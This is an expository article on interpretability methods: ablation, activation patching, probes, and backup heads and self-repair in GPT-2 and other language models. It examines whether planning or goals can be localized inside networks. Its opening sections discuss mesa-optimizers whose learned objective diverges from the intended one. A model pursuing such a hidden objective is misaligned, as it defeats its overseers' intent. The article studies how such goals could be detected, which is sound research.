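# Redundancy, Self-Repair and Probe Artifacts in Claims About Where Networks Plan and Represent Goals

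## What a localization claim says and how it is tested

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the internal values of a trained neural network represent and how its parts compute its outputs. A localization claim is a claim that a named part of a network carries out a given computation or holds given information. Researchers have made such claims about grammar, stored facts and, more recently, planning and goals. They support these claims by removing parts of a network, copying internal values from one run into another, or training small classifiers on those values, but each of these methods can identify the wrong part.

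Planning and goals get special attention because of an argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches through settings of a network's weights, but the trained network may or may not be one. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle well without doing any search, because its designer did the searching. Good performance therefore doesn't show whether a network is an optimizer, which depends on its internal structure.

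When training produces a network that does run such a search, Hubinger and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer and the objective it uses the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever criterion training arrived at that gave good results on the training data, not one a programmer wrote. Suppose an agent earns reward for reaching doors, in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in those mazes. The two objectives would lead to different behavior only in a maze with blue doors and other red objects, which the agent may not encounter until it is already in use.

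If the planner or the goal sat in a separable part of the network, finding that part would be evidence that the network had learned to optimize for something, and reading its contents might show what. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) make this kind of argument in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They say they can point to the planning process and the learned value function of a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and they conclude from this that mesa-optimizers exist. Such an argument is only as strong as the evidence that the parts were identified correctly. Failing to find a separable planner also does not show that a network doesn't plan, because its planning could be spread over thousands of components.

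### Plans, search and goals

The word "planning" covers several things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, define a plan simply as a sequence of future actions. Any agent that goes on acting has one of those in a trivial sense, so what matters is whether the network represents it. Take the network's internal state now, *z*, a possible later state of the game, *s*, and a simple model *m* such as a logistic regression. The network causally represents its plan if two conditions hold:

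- *m* predicts from *z* and *s* the action that the network will take in *s*, accurately enough on average.
- Changing *z* changes the later actions, in such a way that they still agree with *m*.

The second condition is harder to meet. Somebody who had watched many games could predict a fair number of moves from the board alone, and those predictions would provide no evidence about what happens inside the network.

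Under the same definitions, a search algorithm generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and picks the one with the highest value. A network can therefore have a plan without searching, for instance by starting with a rough route and repairing it using rules of thumb. The 2024 study reports that its Sokoban network causally represents a plan. It also concludes, with low confidence, that the network does not search, because the researchers could not find a representation of each candidate plan's value.

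A goal representation is information about an outcome, and the network's choices must depend on that information. Researchers use the phrase both for the location of something an agent heads for, such as an exit, and for the criterion by which the agent ranks its options, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-objective. Finding the first does not establish the second, because a network could hold the location of an exit and take one step towards it at every turn with no plan, search or stored criterion. Hubinger and colleagues also leave open whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent goals, so locating a plan and locating a goal remain separate findings.

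### The parts of a network

An activation is a number that a network computes while it processes a particular input. (A weight, by contrast, stays the same from input to input once training is over.) Networks compute their activations in layers, each from earlier ones. In a transformer, the architecture of most current language models, every token (a word or part of a word) has a running list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it:

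*new stream = old stream + output of attention + output of MLP*

The attention output is a sum over attention heads, which carry information between token positions. The MLP is a small network that works on one position at a time. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the stream as a communication channel that all components read from and write to. Components write by adding to the stream, so its final state is the sum of everything they wrote. A last matrix turns that sum into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token.

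This makes the logit difference a convenient scale for measuring effects. It is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one, which equals the log odds between the two. A component that pushes towards the right answer adds an amount that depends little on what the other components did. Its effect on a probability, however, depends on where the probability started. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

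Many game-playing networks are convolutional, so their activations form a stack of grids laid out like the board. Each grid is called a channel. The Sokoban network has 32 channels in each layer's hidden state, and one of them might have high activations on exactly the squares from which a box will move left. A "component" is any part of a network that researchers can intervene on: a layer, a head, a neuron, a channel, or a direction in activation space (a weighted combination of many activations).

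### Ablation

Ablating a component means overwriting its output with a value that carries no information about the current input, then checking what the network can no longer do. Zero ablation writes zeros, which is easy, but zero has no special meaning for most components, and Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, calls the method generally unprincipled. Mean ablation writes the component's average over a dataset, which can be a value that never occurs. For example, if the activations of two neurons are spread evenly around a circle, their mean is the centre, which no input produces. Resample ablation writes the component's value on some other input. This keeps the activation realistic but makes the result noisy, so McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, used 15 alternative prompts for each measurement.

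Ablation also does not isolate which information a component handles. The prompt "The Colosseum is in" contains the information that the text is English, that the sentence states a fact about a place, and that the place is the Colosseum. If removing a component makes the model stop answering "Rome", that component might have handled any of these.

### Activation patching in two directions

Activation patching is the more targeted tool. Researchers take two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". They run the network on the original input (the clean run) and on the altered input, which has a different answer (the corrupted run), then copy a component's activation from one run into the other. Patching only detects components that respond differently to the two prompts, so it can locate the parts that process the landmark but will miss the parts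 that recognise English.

Denoising copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run. It tests sufficiency, meaning whether that one activation restores the original answer. Noising copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run and tests necessity, meaning whether the answer breaks. The two tests are not symmetric, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a component C that computes a logical function of two others, A and B.

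- If C needs both A and B, restoring either one in a corrupted run achieves nothing, because the other is still wrong. Corrupting either one in a clean run breaks the answer. Only the necessity test finds them.
- If C needs just one of A and B, corrupting either achieves nothing, because the other still does the job. Restoring either brings the answer back. Only the sufficiency test finds them.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) generalizes this. Corrupted-into-clean patching cannot recover a complete OR gate, and clean-into-corrupted patching cannot recover a complete AND gate, but both recover components whose contributions add up. The paper also notes that most methods for finding circuits (sets of components that jointly produce a behaviour) rely on corrupted-into-clean patching, which misses redundant parts.

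Sufficiency tests can also mislead about where a computation happens, because a component late in the network has already received the results of everything before it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron alone restores the answer, but restoring the head alone does not, even though the neuron depends on the head. A site can thus be sufficient just because the computation ended there or passed through it. In the extreme case, the network's last layer is sufficient for any output.

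Barez and colleagues write that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour. The apparent location can also change with the choice of corruption, the number of layers patched together and the metric.

### Total effects and direct effects

When researchers ablate a component and let the rest of the network run, the later components receive altered inputs and change their own outputs. The measured change in the answer includes all of that. It is the total effect. The direct effect leaves it out: researchers change the component and hold every other component at the value it had in the original run. With *Y* for the output and *Z* for the component, McGrath and colleagues define them as follows (in slightly simplified notation):

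*total effect = Y(Z changed, everything later free to respond) − Y(original)*

*direct effect = Y(Z changed, everything else held fixed) − Y(original)*

In a transformer, the direct effect takes little compute to estimate. The final state is a sum of component outputs, so one can pass a single component's output through the last matrix, holding the network's final rescaling step fixed, to see how much it added to the answer's logit. Components that act only by feeding others have a direct effect near zero but may have a large total effect.

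McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers of the language model they studied, removal did less damage than the direct effect indicated, even though removing a component can also disrupt others that depend on it. Later components had changed their contributions in ways that preserved part of the output. This response is called self-repair or the hydra effect. A backup component is one that has little effect in the intact network but a large effect after such a removal. The standard example is the backup attention heads in the small language model GPT-2.

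### Probes and their three checks

A probe is a small model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a variable, such as a word's part of speech or the direction in which a box will move, from a network's activations at a given site. If the probe predicts well on new inputs, the variable is decodable at that site, but this does not show that the network uses it there. If a linear probe fails, the network may still encode the variable in a form that the probe cannot detect.

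One check is to train the same probe on the raw input. Every activation is a function of the input, and *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) observes that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that loses no information. The probe may then be solving the problem by itself. For example, it may be able to predict future moves in a puzzle from the board alone, because boxes often go to the nearest target and the board shows where that is. Only the margin over the raw-input probe is evidence that the network has computed something.

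Hewitt and Liang introduced the control task to measure how much a probe can memorise. They randomly assigned each English word one of the 45 part-of-speech labels and trained probes to predict these labels from the activations of ELMo, an earlier language model. They call the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the random one its selectivity. A linear probe got 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one, a gap of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, a gap of 4.5 points. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the second could have learned almost any labelling.

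The control can even change which layer appears to best encode a property. Part-of-speech probes are more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but they are more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may score well on accuracy because word identity is easier to access there.

A control has to test for the shortcut that a probe could use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes might have predicted success or failure just from a state's position in the sequence, so one control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers the paper focuses on beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

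No control on labels can show use, however, and for that researchers have to intervene. They shift the activations along the direction that the probe has found and see whether behaviour follows, or they erase the direction. For an activation vector *h* and a probe direction *w*, erasure means

*h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w*

which sets the component of *h* along *w* to zero. If behaviour suffers, the network probably used the information. If nothing happens, the result is much weaker than it looks. Barez and colleagues warn that redundant representations or other pathways may have preserved the behaviour, and *Refit the Probe* (2026) has the point in its subtitle: single-direction ablation is not a necessity test. The same variable may still be decodable along some other direction, and a newly trained probe is the way to find out. Passing the control task gives no protection here. The probes in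 that paper reached at least 99.97% on a parity task while the control probes stayed at 50%.

### A network small enough to work by hand

Suppose an input supports the right answer with strength *x*, which is 3 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Component A contributes *x* towards the right answer. Component B comes later and contributes whatever is missing, max(0, *x* − A). The output is A + B, where A and B stand for the two components' contributions. McGrath and colleagues explain self-repair with a very similar toy model.

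On the clean input, component A contributes 3, component B contributes 0, and the output is 3. If we remove only A, B contributes 3 instead, so the output stays at 3. If we remove only B, the output also stays at 3, because B was contributing 0. If we remove both, the output falls to 0. To measure A's direct effect, we remove A while holding B at 0, and the output again falls by 3.

We can add a third site, C, that copies A but that nothing reads. The last column of this table shows the results for a probe whose task is to distinguish clean from corrupted inputs.

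| Site | Writes on clean input | Cost of removing it alone | Size of direct effect | Cost of removing it once A is gone | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 | – | 100% |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 50% (chance) |
| C | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Ablating one component at a time can hide a component's importance. Each ablation has no effect, so a researcher might conclude that the computation has no particular location. That understates locality, because A does all of the computation in the intact run. A researcher who notices A's direct effect and concludes that the answer depends on A overstates locality, because the answer survives without A. Patching A from the clean run into the corrupted run restores the output to 3, while patching it from the corrupted run into the clean run changes nothing, so A is sufficient but not necessary. Patching B has no effect in either direction,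 because B writes 0 in both runs. Detecting B's role requires removing A first.

Philosophers of causation call this situation preemption. Mueller illustrates it with Suzy and Billy, who each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first and breaks it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so the breaking does not depend on her throw even though her rock caused it. If both rocks hit at the same time (overdetermination), neither throw makes a difference alone, so there is no first cause to remove before looking for the second. Testing combinations of components would settle the question, but 100 components already form 4,950 pairs, and there are far too many larger sets to test.

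In practice, the size of this problem depends on how complete the compensation is. Mueller grants that parallel causes in neural networks mostly add up, which leaves each of them visible, and knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model as of 2024. Backups are also usually incomplete. If B made up only 70% of the loss, about the share that McGrath and colleagues report for the middle layers of their model, the measured effect of removing A would be 0.9, which is easy to detect but less than a third of what A contributes.

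Changing the type of ablation does not stop B from compensating. If clean and corrupted inputs are equally common, mean ablation sets A to 1.5, B supplies the other 1.5, and the measured effect is again zero. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues similarly that in real models, zero, mean and resample ablation are different doses on a single scale, and that ablation only releases a capacity to compensate that was already there. A direct effect of 3 with a total effect of 0 also does not prove that there is a backup. The same values result if B always writes −A, because B then cancels A's contribution and the output is 0 with or without A.

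**Readable but unused information.** The probe scores 100% at C, but patching C has no effect in either direction. Calling C the place where the network keeps the answer overstates locality, because nothing in the network uses what C stores. The probe and a removal test together cannot distinguish C from A, because the probe scores 100% at both and removing either one does not hurt performance. Identifying which one the network uses requires measuring A's direct effect or patching clean activations into a corrupted run. The raw-input check does not help in this network, because *x* is present in the input and A would fail the check along with C.

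A patching method can itself produce the location it appears to find. Researchers often patch only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction (subspace patching), and they may train that direction to have a large effect. For example, suppose that after B and C have both been computed, the pair (B, C) is (0, 3) in the clean run and (0, 0) in the corrupted run. Patching the entire pair from clean into corrupted leaves both B and the output at 0. Along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, the two runs differ by 3/√2, so patching only that direction changes the corrupted state to (1.5, 1.5). B now writes 1.5, and the output rises from 0 to 1.5, half its clean value.

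Patching part of the state therefore has more effect than patching all of it. C varies with the input but has no effect, while B affects the output but does not vary. Patching along the diagonal turns variation in C into a change in B, which the network never does on its own. The diagonal also has the largest effect of any direction in this plane, so a procedure trained to maximise the effect would settle on it. The result would be sharp and replicable, but it would overstate locality. Patching the whole state, with nothing learned or selected, exposes the error here.

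## Backup attention heads in GPT-2's name-completion circuit

The best-documented backup components in a real network are eight attention heads in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, came across them while studying how the model completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject, which appears twice. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

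A simple way to solve the task is to list the names, cross out any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues traced something like this procedure to 26 heads in seven classes. Early heads detect that "John" has occurred before. A middle group, the S-inhibition heads (S for subject), carries that information to the end of the sentence, where it steers the last group, the name-mover heads, away from "John". The name-mover heads copy the remaining name into the output.

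An attention head gives each earlier token a weight and copies information from it in proportion to that weight. The name-mover heads give the correct name an average weight of 0.59. To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five strongest predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

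The researchers found the name-movers by measuring each head's direct effect on the correct name's lead. To do this, they replaced the head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero) had a large positive effect on the lead. Two others reduced it.

### How the backups came to light

Most classes in the circuit contain several heads that do similar work. To check whether they had missed any such heads, Wang and colleagues removed all three name-movers at once by mean ablation. The logit difference fell by only 5%. When they measured direct effects again in the ablated model, heads that had contributed little before were now the main contributors. They kept the eight that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, and called them backup name-movers. They describe this selection as arbitrary.

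The eight backup heads do not all behave the same way. Four resemble name-movers in what they attend to and what they write. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, one attends more to the first "John", and one attends to the second "John". Wang and colleagues guessed that the redundancy came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favours networks that still work when parts are missing, but they did not test this.

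The usual check on a circuit, called faithfulness, would not have revealed the backups. Researchers remove everything outside the circuit and see whether what remains still does the task. The 26 heads alone kept 87% of the logit difference. A smaller circuit, without the backups or the two heads that push against the answer, came even closer to the full model.

Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test. With *F* for the average logit difference, *C* for the circuit, *N* for the whole network and *K* for any set of heads in the circuit, the gap

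*|F(C without K) − F(N without K)|*

should be small for every *K*. A circuit that lacks the backups fails when *K* is the set of name-movers, because the whole network recovers from the loss and the circuit doesn't. The 26-head circuit passed when the researchers removed one class at a time. But a search for the worst choices of *K* found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference, and most of those sets mixed heads from several classes in ways that the researchers could not interpret.

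### How much single removals miss

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the redundancy again, using zero ablation and a single sentence template. The intact model's margin between the two names was 2.57.

| Heads removed | Separate effects, summed | Effect of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name-movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

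Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times the damage that their separate effects predict. Neither testing heads one at a time nor testing each group would have suggested this, since each group seems to account for little more than a tenth of the margin. Yet the direct contributions of the three name-movers add up to 2.52 in the intact model, nearly the whole margin. The gap between joint and separate removal can be much larger. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained small transformers to reverse and sort sequences, and found a group of early components whose joint removal did 14 times the damage that individual removals predicted.

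In GPT-2, the direct contribution of the eight backups rises from 0.57 to 1.68 when the name-movers are removed. Gong and colleagues tested whether this rise matters by removing the name-movers while holding the backups at their original outputs. The margin fell by a further 0.57, so the rise does help preserve the answer. The combined contribution of all the other heads also rose, from −0.77 to +0.39, which is slightly more than the backups' increase. Some of that change came from heads that had been suppressing the answer. About half of the margin remains even when all eleven name-movers and backups are removed.

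### Measuring the growth of an effect

Wang and colleagues found the backups by looking at the damaged model. Conditional co-ablation, the method that Gong and colleagues propose, turns this into a general score. It starts from a main set *M* that the researcher supplies, here the three name-movers. Write *z* for the model's logits, with a subscript for whatever has been removed. The effect of removing a candidate head *u* is then

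*with M present: δ(u) = z − z₍u₎*

*with M removed: δ(u | M) = z₍M₎ − z₍M and u₎*

Each effect is a list of changes, one for every token in the vocabulary. To turn such a list *v* into one number, Gong and colleagues take its variance, weighting each token by the probability *p* that the intact model gives it, and average over prompts:

*E(v) = average of Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²*

Here *v̄* is the weighted mean of the changes. Subtracting it discards any shift that affects all logits equally, since such a shift leaves the predictions as they were. The score is the growth between the two states:

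*growth(u) = E(δ(u | M)) − E(δ(u))*

A head scores zero if removing it has no effect in either state or the same effect in both. The subtraction is needed because heads that were important all along would otherwise fill the top of the list. For the 141 heads outside the main set, the method takes 283 passes through the prompts in addition to the intact run.

In the three-site network worked by hand earlier, growth after a removal distinguishes the backup B from the unused copy C. A researcher could also distinguish them without removing anything, because B writes 0 on the clean input and C writes 3.

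### A backup that looks irrelevant

Gong and colleagues prove that intact measurements can fail completely by building a case in which even that clue is missing. Take a backup *b* and an irrelevant component *n*, both with activation 1. The main set supplies a signal *q*, which is 1 while the set is present and 0 once it is removed. The support for the right answer is

*q + (1 − q) · b*

and *n* does not appear in the formula. While *q* is 1, the second term is multiplied by zero and the support is 1 whatever *b* does. The two components then have the same activation (1), the same effect when removed (0) and the same gradient (0), so any score calculated from these three quantities must rank them equally. Now remove the main set. The support becomes equal to *b*, which is still 1, so the answer survives. Removing *b* as well takes the support to 0, while removing *n* changes nothing.

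The proof covers only information about each component by itself. It does not rule out finding backups from the network's weights, from what a head attends to, or from how its activity varies with that of other heads. Real backups are also rarely as silent as *b*.

What the second removal exposes is an interaction, meaning the part of a joint effect that the separate effects do not account for. For a main component *m* and a backup *b*:

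*I(m, b) = δ(m and b) − δ(m) − δ(b)*

In the example, the interaction *I*(*m*, *b*) is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. Once *m* is gone, the effect of removing *b* is δ(*m* and *b*) − δ(*m*), which equals δ(*b*) + *I*(*m*, *b*), so removing *m* changes the backup's effect by exactly the interaction. The same arithmetic works on the GPT-2 figures if we treat each group of heads as one component. The interaction is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, and the effect of removing the backups is 0.30 with the name-movers present and 1.02 without them.

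With three heads in the main set *M*, a candidate *u* can interact with each head, each pair, and all three together, which makes seven terms. Gong and colleagues prove that the change in the candidate's effect is the sum of these terms. The joint effect of any set is the sum of the interactions within it, so when we subtract the effect of *M* from the effect of *M* and *u*, every term that doesn't involve *u* cancels. We can therefore get the total from two measurements per candidate without computing each term, although terms of opposite sign can cancel within that total.

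The score squares the effects, which gives heads that were already active an advantage over dormant ones. If an effect is a single number *e* that grows by *d*, the score is (*e* + *d*)² − *e*² = 2*ed* + *d*². An effect that grows from 1.0 to 1.2 scores 0.44, while one that grows from 0 to 0.5 scores 0.25. Dividing one effect by the other removes this advantage, but the ratio becomes unstable when the intact effect is close to zero.

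### Recovery of the known backups

Gong and colleagues tested the rankings against the eight heads that Wang and colleagues labeled as backups. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head from the rest. Random rankings would give an average AUC of 0.5.

| Ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head from the intact model | 0.603 |
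| Best gradient-based score on the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect once the name-movers are gone, without subtraction | 0.758 |
| Correlation with the name-movers' activity in the intact model | 0.93 |
| Growth | 0.941 |
| Change in direct contribution to the margin between the names | 0.971 |
| Ratio of the two effects | 0.984 |

Ranking heads by growth gives an AUC of 0.941 but still mixes backups with other heads. The top eight heads include four of the eight backups, and the top twenty include about six. The size of growth's advantage over single removal also depends on the type of ablation. Using mean ablation instead of zero ablation raises the AUC to 0.753 for single removal and 0.974 for growth.

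Gong and colleagues tested whether removing any three important heads would disturb the model enough to bring out the same eight backups. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name-movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. When these sets were used in place of the name-movers as the main set, the AUC on new prompts averaged 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. This is the paper's most convincing result because it ties the recovered backups to the particular heads they replace.

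The 0.971 comes from a simpler measure, the change in each head's direct contribution to the difference between the two names when the name-movers are removed. Unlike growth, this measure requires knowing which two answers to compare. It is also close to how Wang and colleagues picked the eight backup heads, so it should do well on them. To avoid this circularity, Gong and colleagues also built a second set of five reference heads using only the intact model. On that set, growth scored 0.983, the direct-contribution measure 0.985 and single removal 0.444.

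The label "backup name-mover" also covers both heads that respond to the loss of the name-movers and heads that were doing similar work all along. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) replaced heads' outputs with their values on sentences with three unrelated names. They found that three of the eight backups have about the same effect whether or not the name-movers are present. All three are among the four that most resemble name-movers. The effect grew most clearly in two heads that resemble them less closely. Without the name-movers, head 10.2 went from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 went from hurting the answer (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24). These results don't contradict those of Wang and colleagues, who ranked direct effects, a different measurement.

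Gong and colleagues then asked whether the recovered heads repair the circuit. They removed the name-movers from the full model and from the circuit alone, and measured incompleteness as the gap between the resulting drops in the margin. The circuit without backups had a gap of 0.47. Adding the top eight heads by growth reduced it to 0.24, better than the documented circuit's 0.30, while adding eight random heads gave 0.50. However, adding the top eight heads by effect after removal, without subtracting their effect before it, reduced the gap further, to 0.18, and only one of those eight is a labelled backup. A smaller gap is therefore evidence that the circuit responds more like the full model, but only weak evidence that the added heads are the backups.

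### Other models

No other circuit has labelled backups, so the tests elsewhere are indirect. Gong and colleagues tested eight models from six families, with 160 million to 8 billion parameters, on continuing random sequences that repeat. Induction heads produce much of this continuation by finding the previous occurrence of the current token and copying what followed it. The researchers used each model's four strongest induction heads as the main set, then removed them together with the ten other heads that had the highest growth.

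In all eight models, removing the main set and the ten heads chosen by growth did 1.9 to 22 times as much damage as removing the main set and ten random heads. But removing the ten heads with the largest single-removal effects instead did more damage than this in three models, and one gradient-based score had a slightly higher average across families than growth (6.86 against 6.70). Total damage also cannot distinguish a backup from a head that was already contributing before the main set was removed. These results show that growth picks out heads relevant to the task in other models, but they provide little evidence about whether it finds backups there.

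Gong and colleagues ran a more direct test, using four classes of head from the name-completion circuit as main sets and testing each with three prompt formats. After removing a main set, they held each remaining head at its original output and measured how much further performance fell. A head's growth correlated positively with this loss in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

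### When the main part is unknown

Conditional co-ablation needs a main set of heads to remove but doesn't provide a way to find one. One way to look for this set is to restore activations. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked GPT-2's 144 heads in two ways, by corrupting each head in a clean run and by restoring each head in a corrupted run. Name-mover 9.9 ranked 1st by restoration (effect 2.58) but 12th by corruption (effect 0.29). The four backups that resemble name-movers ranked between 4th and 12th by restoration and between 15th and 128th by corruption.

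Restoration can also miss heads that belong to the circuit. The circuit includes nine heads that help detect the repeated name, and corruption ranked all of them in the top 26. Restoration ranked only one of them that high, because their output is of little use while the later heads are still processing a corrupted sentence. The two rankings agreed more closely when the corrupted sentence swapped the two names (a correlation of 0.92) than when it contained three unrelated names (0.51).

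The method in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* runs both searches and marks as redundant any connection that only restoration finds. On the name-completion task, the redundant connections into a given component came almost entirely from heads with the same function, as expected of backups. The method requires no main set, but it does require a pair of inputs with different correct answers.

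Researchers might suspect that an agent represents a goal, not know where, and find that removing its components one at a time doesn't change its behaviour. In the name-completion circuit, the main heads and the backups both looked minor when removed separately, so this result is compatible with a redundant goal circuit as well as with no goal circuit. Guessing which heads form the main set is unlikely to help, because any guess produces a ranking with some heads at the top, and without labelled backups nobody could see that its AUC was 0.40. The researchers would have to check the top heads separately, for example by holding them at their original outputs and seeing whether the behaviour then fails.

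Even one correct component would help a lot, however. With a single name-mover as the main set, the AUC was 0.94. Adding unrelated heads to the three name-movers lowered it gradually, from 0.92 with one extra head to 0.74 with four. Finding that first component is the hard part. Wang and colleagues could look for heads that write directly to the two names, but a goal representation may act only through later components that choose the actions, and its direct effect would then be near zero. Restoring activations between two situations that differ only in the goal seems a better place to start, if researchers can construct such a pair.

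## Self-repair in Chinchilla and later language models

Wang and colleagues found backup heads in a small model doing one templated task, and they suspected that dropout had produced them. McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in a larger model trained without dropout, a 32-layer model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and tracked the logit of the model's own top answer. For each prompt, they measured every layer's direct effect on that logit, removed one layer by resample ablation, and remeasured the later layers' direct effects.

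In one example of the hydra effect, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. In the intact run, many late MLP layers pushed the top answer's logit down, which the researchers call erasure. After the removal, they pushed it down less. Both changes help preserve the answer, but only the first looks like one component taking over from another.

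To see how general this was, McGrath and colleagues removed each layer in turn on every prompt and compared the total change in all later layers with the removed layer's direct contribution. At layer 23, a linear fit between the two explained 92% of the variance. The slope was below 1 for every layer past the 13th, so later layers typically made up for only part of the loss (about 70% in the middle layers). The relationship does not hold in the early or last layers. Early layers contribute almost nothing directly, though removing them does great damage, and the last layers have few layers after them to respond.

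The response also comes less from attention layers and more from MLPs as depth increases. At layer 23, nearly all of it came from MLPs that suppressed the answer less. Layer 23 is therefore a poor example of takeover, even though it fits best, because hardly any other attention layer increased its contribution.

Dropout cannot be the general cause of self-repair, because this model repaired itself without it, though dropout may still have played a part in GPT-2. The study removed whole layers, each with many heads, so its results cannot show which heads respond or what they respond to. They also cannot show whether layer 20 restored only the answer's logit or also supplied information that other layers had been getting from layer 18.

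### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed one attention head at a time and used ordinary text instead of a chosen task. They tested models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, in most cases on a million tokens. Their measure is

*self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect*

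If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers of every model showed self-repair on the tokens where they contributed most. The repair was usually incomplete, so removing a head still did some damage. It was also very noisy. For the same head, it was close to zero on some tokens and larger than the head's original contribution on others, where the model did better without the head. Averages like the 70% for Chinchilla are therefore a poor guide to any single prediction.

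Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed repair. Pythia models compute a layer's attention and MLP outputs in parallel, so no attention head or MLP comes after these heads. Only the final normalization could have produced the repair.

**Rescaling.** Before the last matrix turns the residual stream into logits, the network divides the stream by a number *S* proportional to its length. A head that strongly favours the right token usually points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The network then divides by a smaller number, *S′*, which magnifies everything that remains. For a head in the last layer,

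*change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect*

Suppose the old logit is 12, the head contributed 1, and *S/S′* is 1.03. The first term is +0.36 and the second is −1.03, so the logit falls by 0.67 instead of 1. About a third of the loss is recovered, although no other component's output changed.

Rushing and Nanda measured how the length of the residual stream changed when they ablated a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. The stream got shorter on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Across many layers and models, rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They capped each percentage between 0 and 100% because the raw values were too extreme to average, and they treat the result as a sign that the mechanism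 matters rather than as a precise estimate.

**Neurons that stop erasing.** Suppose component P adds *x* to the correct token's logit, and a later neuron N responds to P by subtracting 0.7*x*, for a net effect of 0.3*x*. If we remove P, N subtracts nothing, so the logit falls by only 0.3*x* even though P's direct effect was *x*. The 0.7*x* difference counts as self-repair, although N has only stopped cancelling part of P's effect and hasn't taken over P's function. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

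Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often account for much of an MLP layer's repair. In Llama-7B, whose layers have 11,008 neurons each, the top neuron made up for 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. Most of the top repairing neurons had been suppressing the correct token in the intact model. These neurons varied by prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly, and their changes partly cancelled out. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

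### Doses and counterweights

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that later components always respond to a signal at a fixed rate, so none of them has to switch on when researchers delete the signal. An ordinary ablation can't test this because it compares only two states, and a straight line fits any two points.

The researchers therefore varied the signal by degrees. Four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judged statements true or false, and each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the asserted fact. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Write *a* for such a neuron's activation on the current prompt, *a′* for its activation on the partner, and *m* for the midpoint of the two. Setting the neuron to a value *v* then gives the dose (rearranged slightly from the paper)

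*λ = 2(v − m) / (a − a′)*

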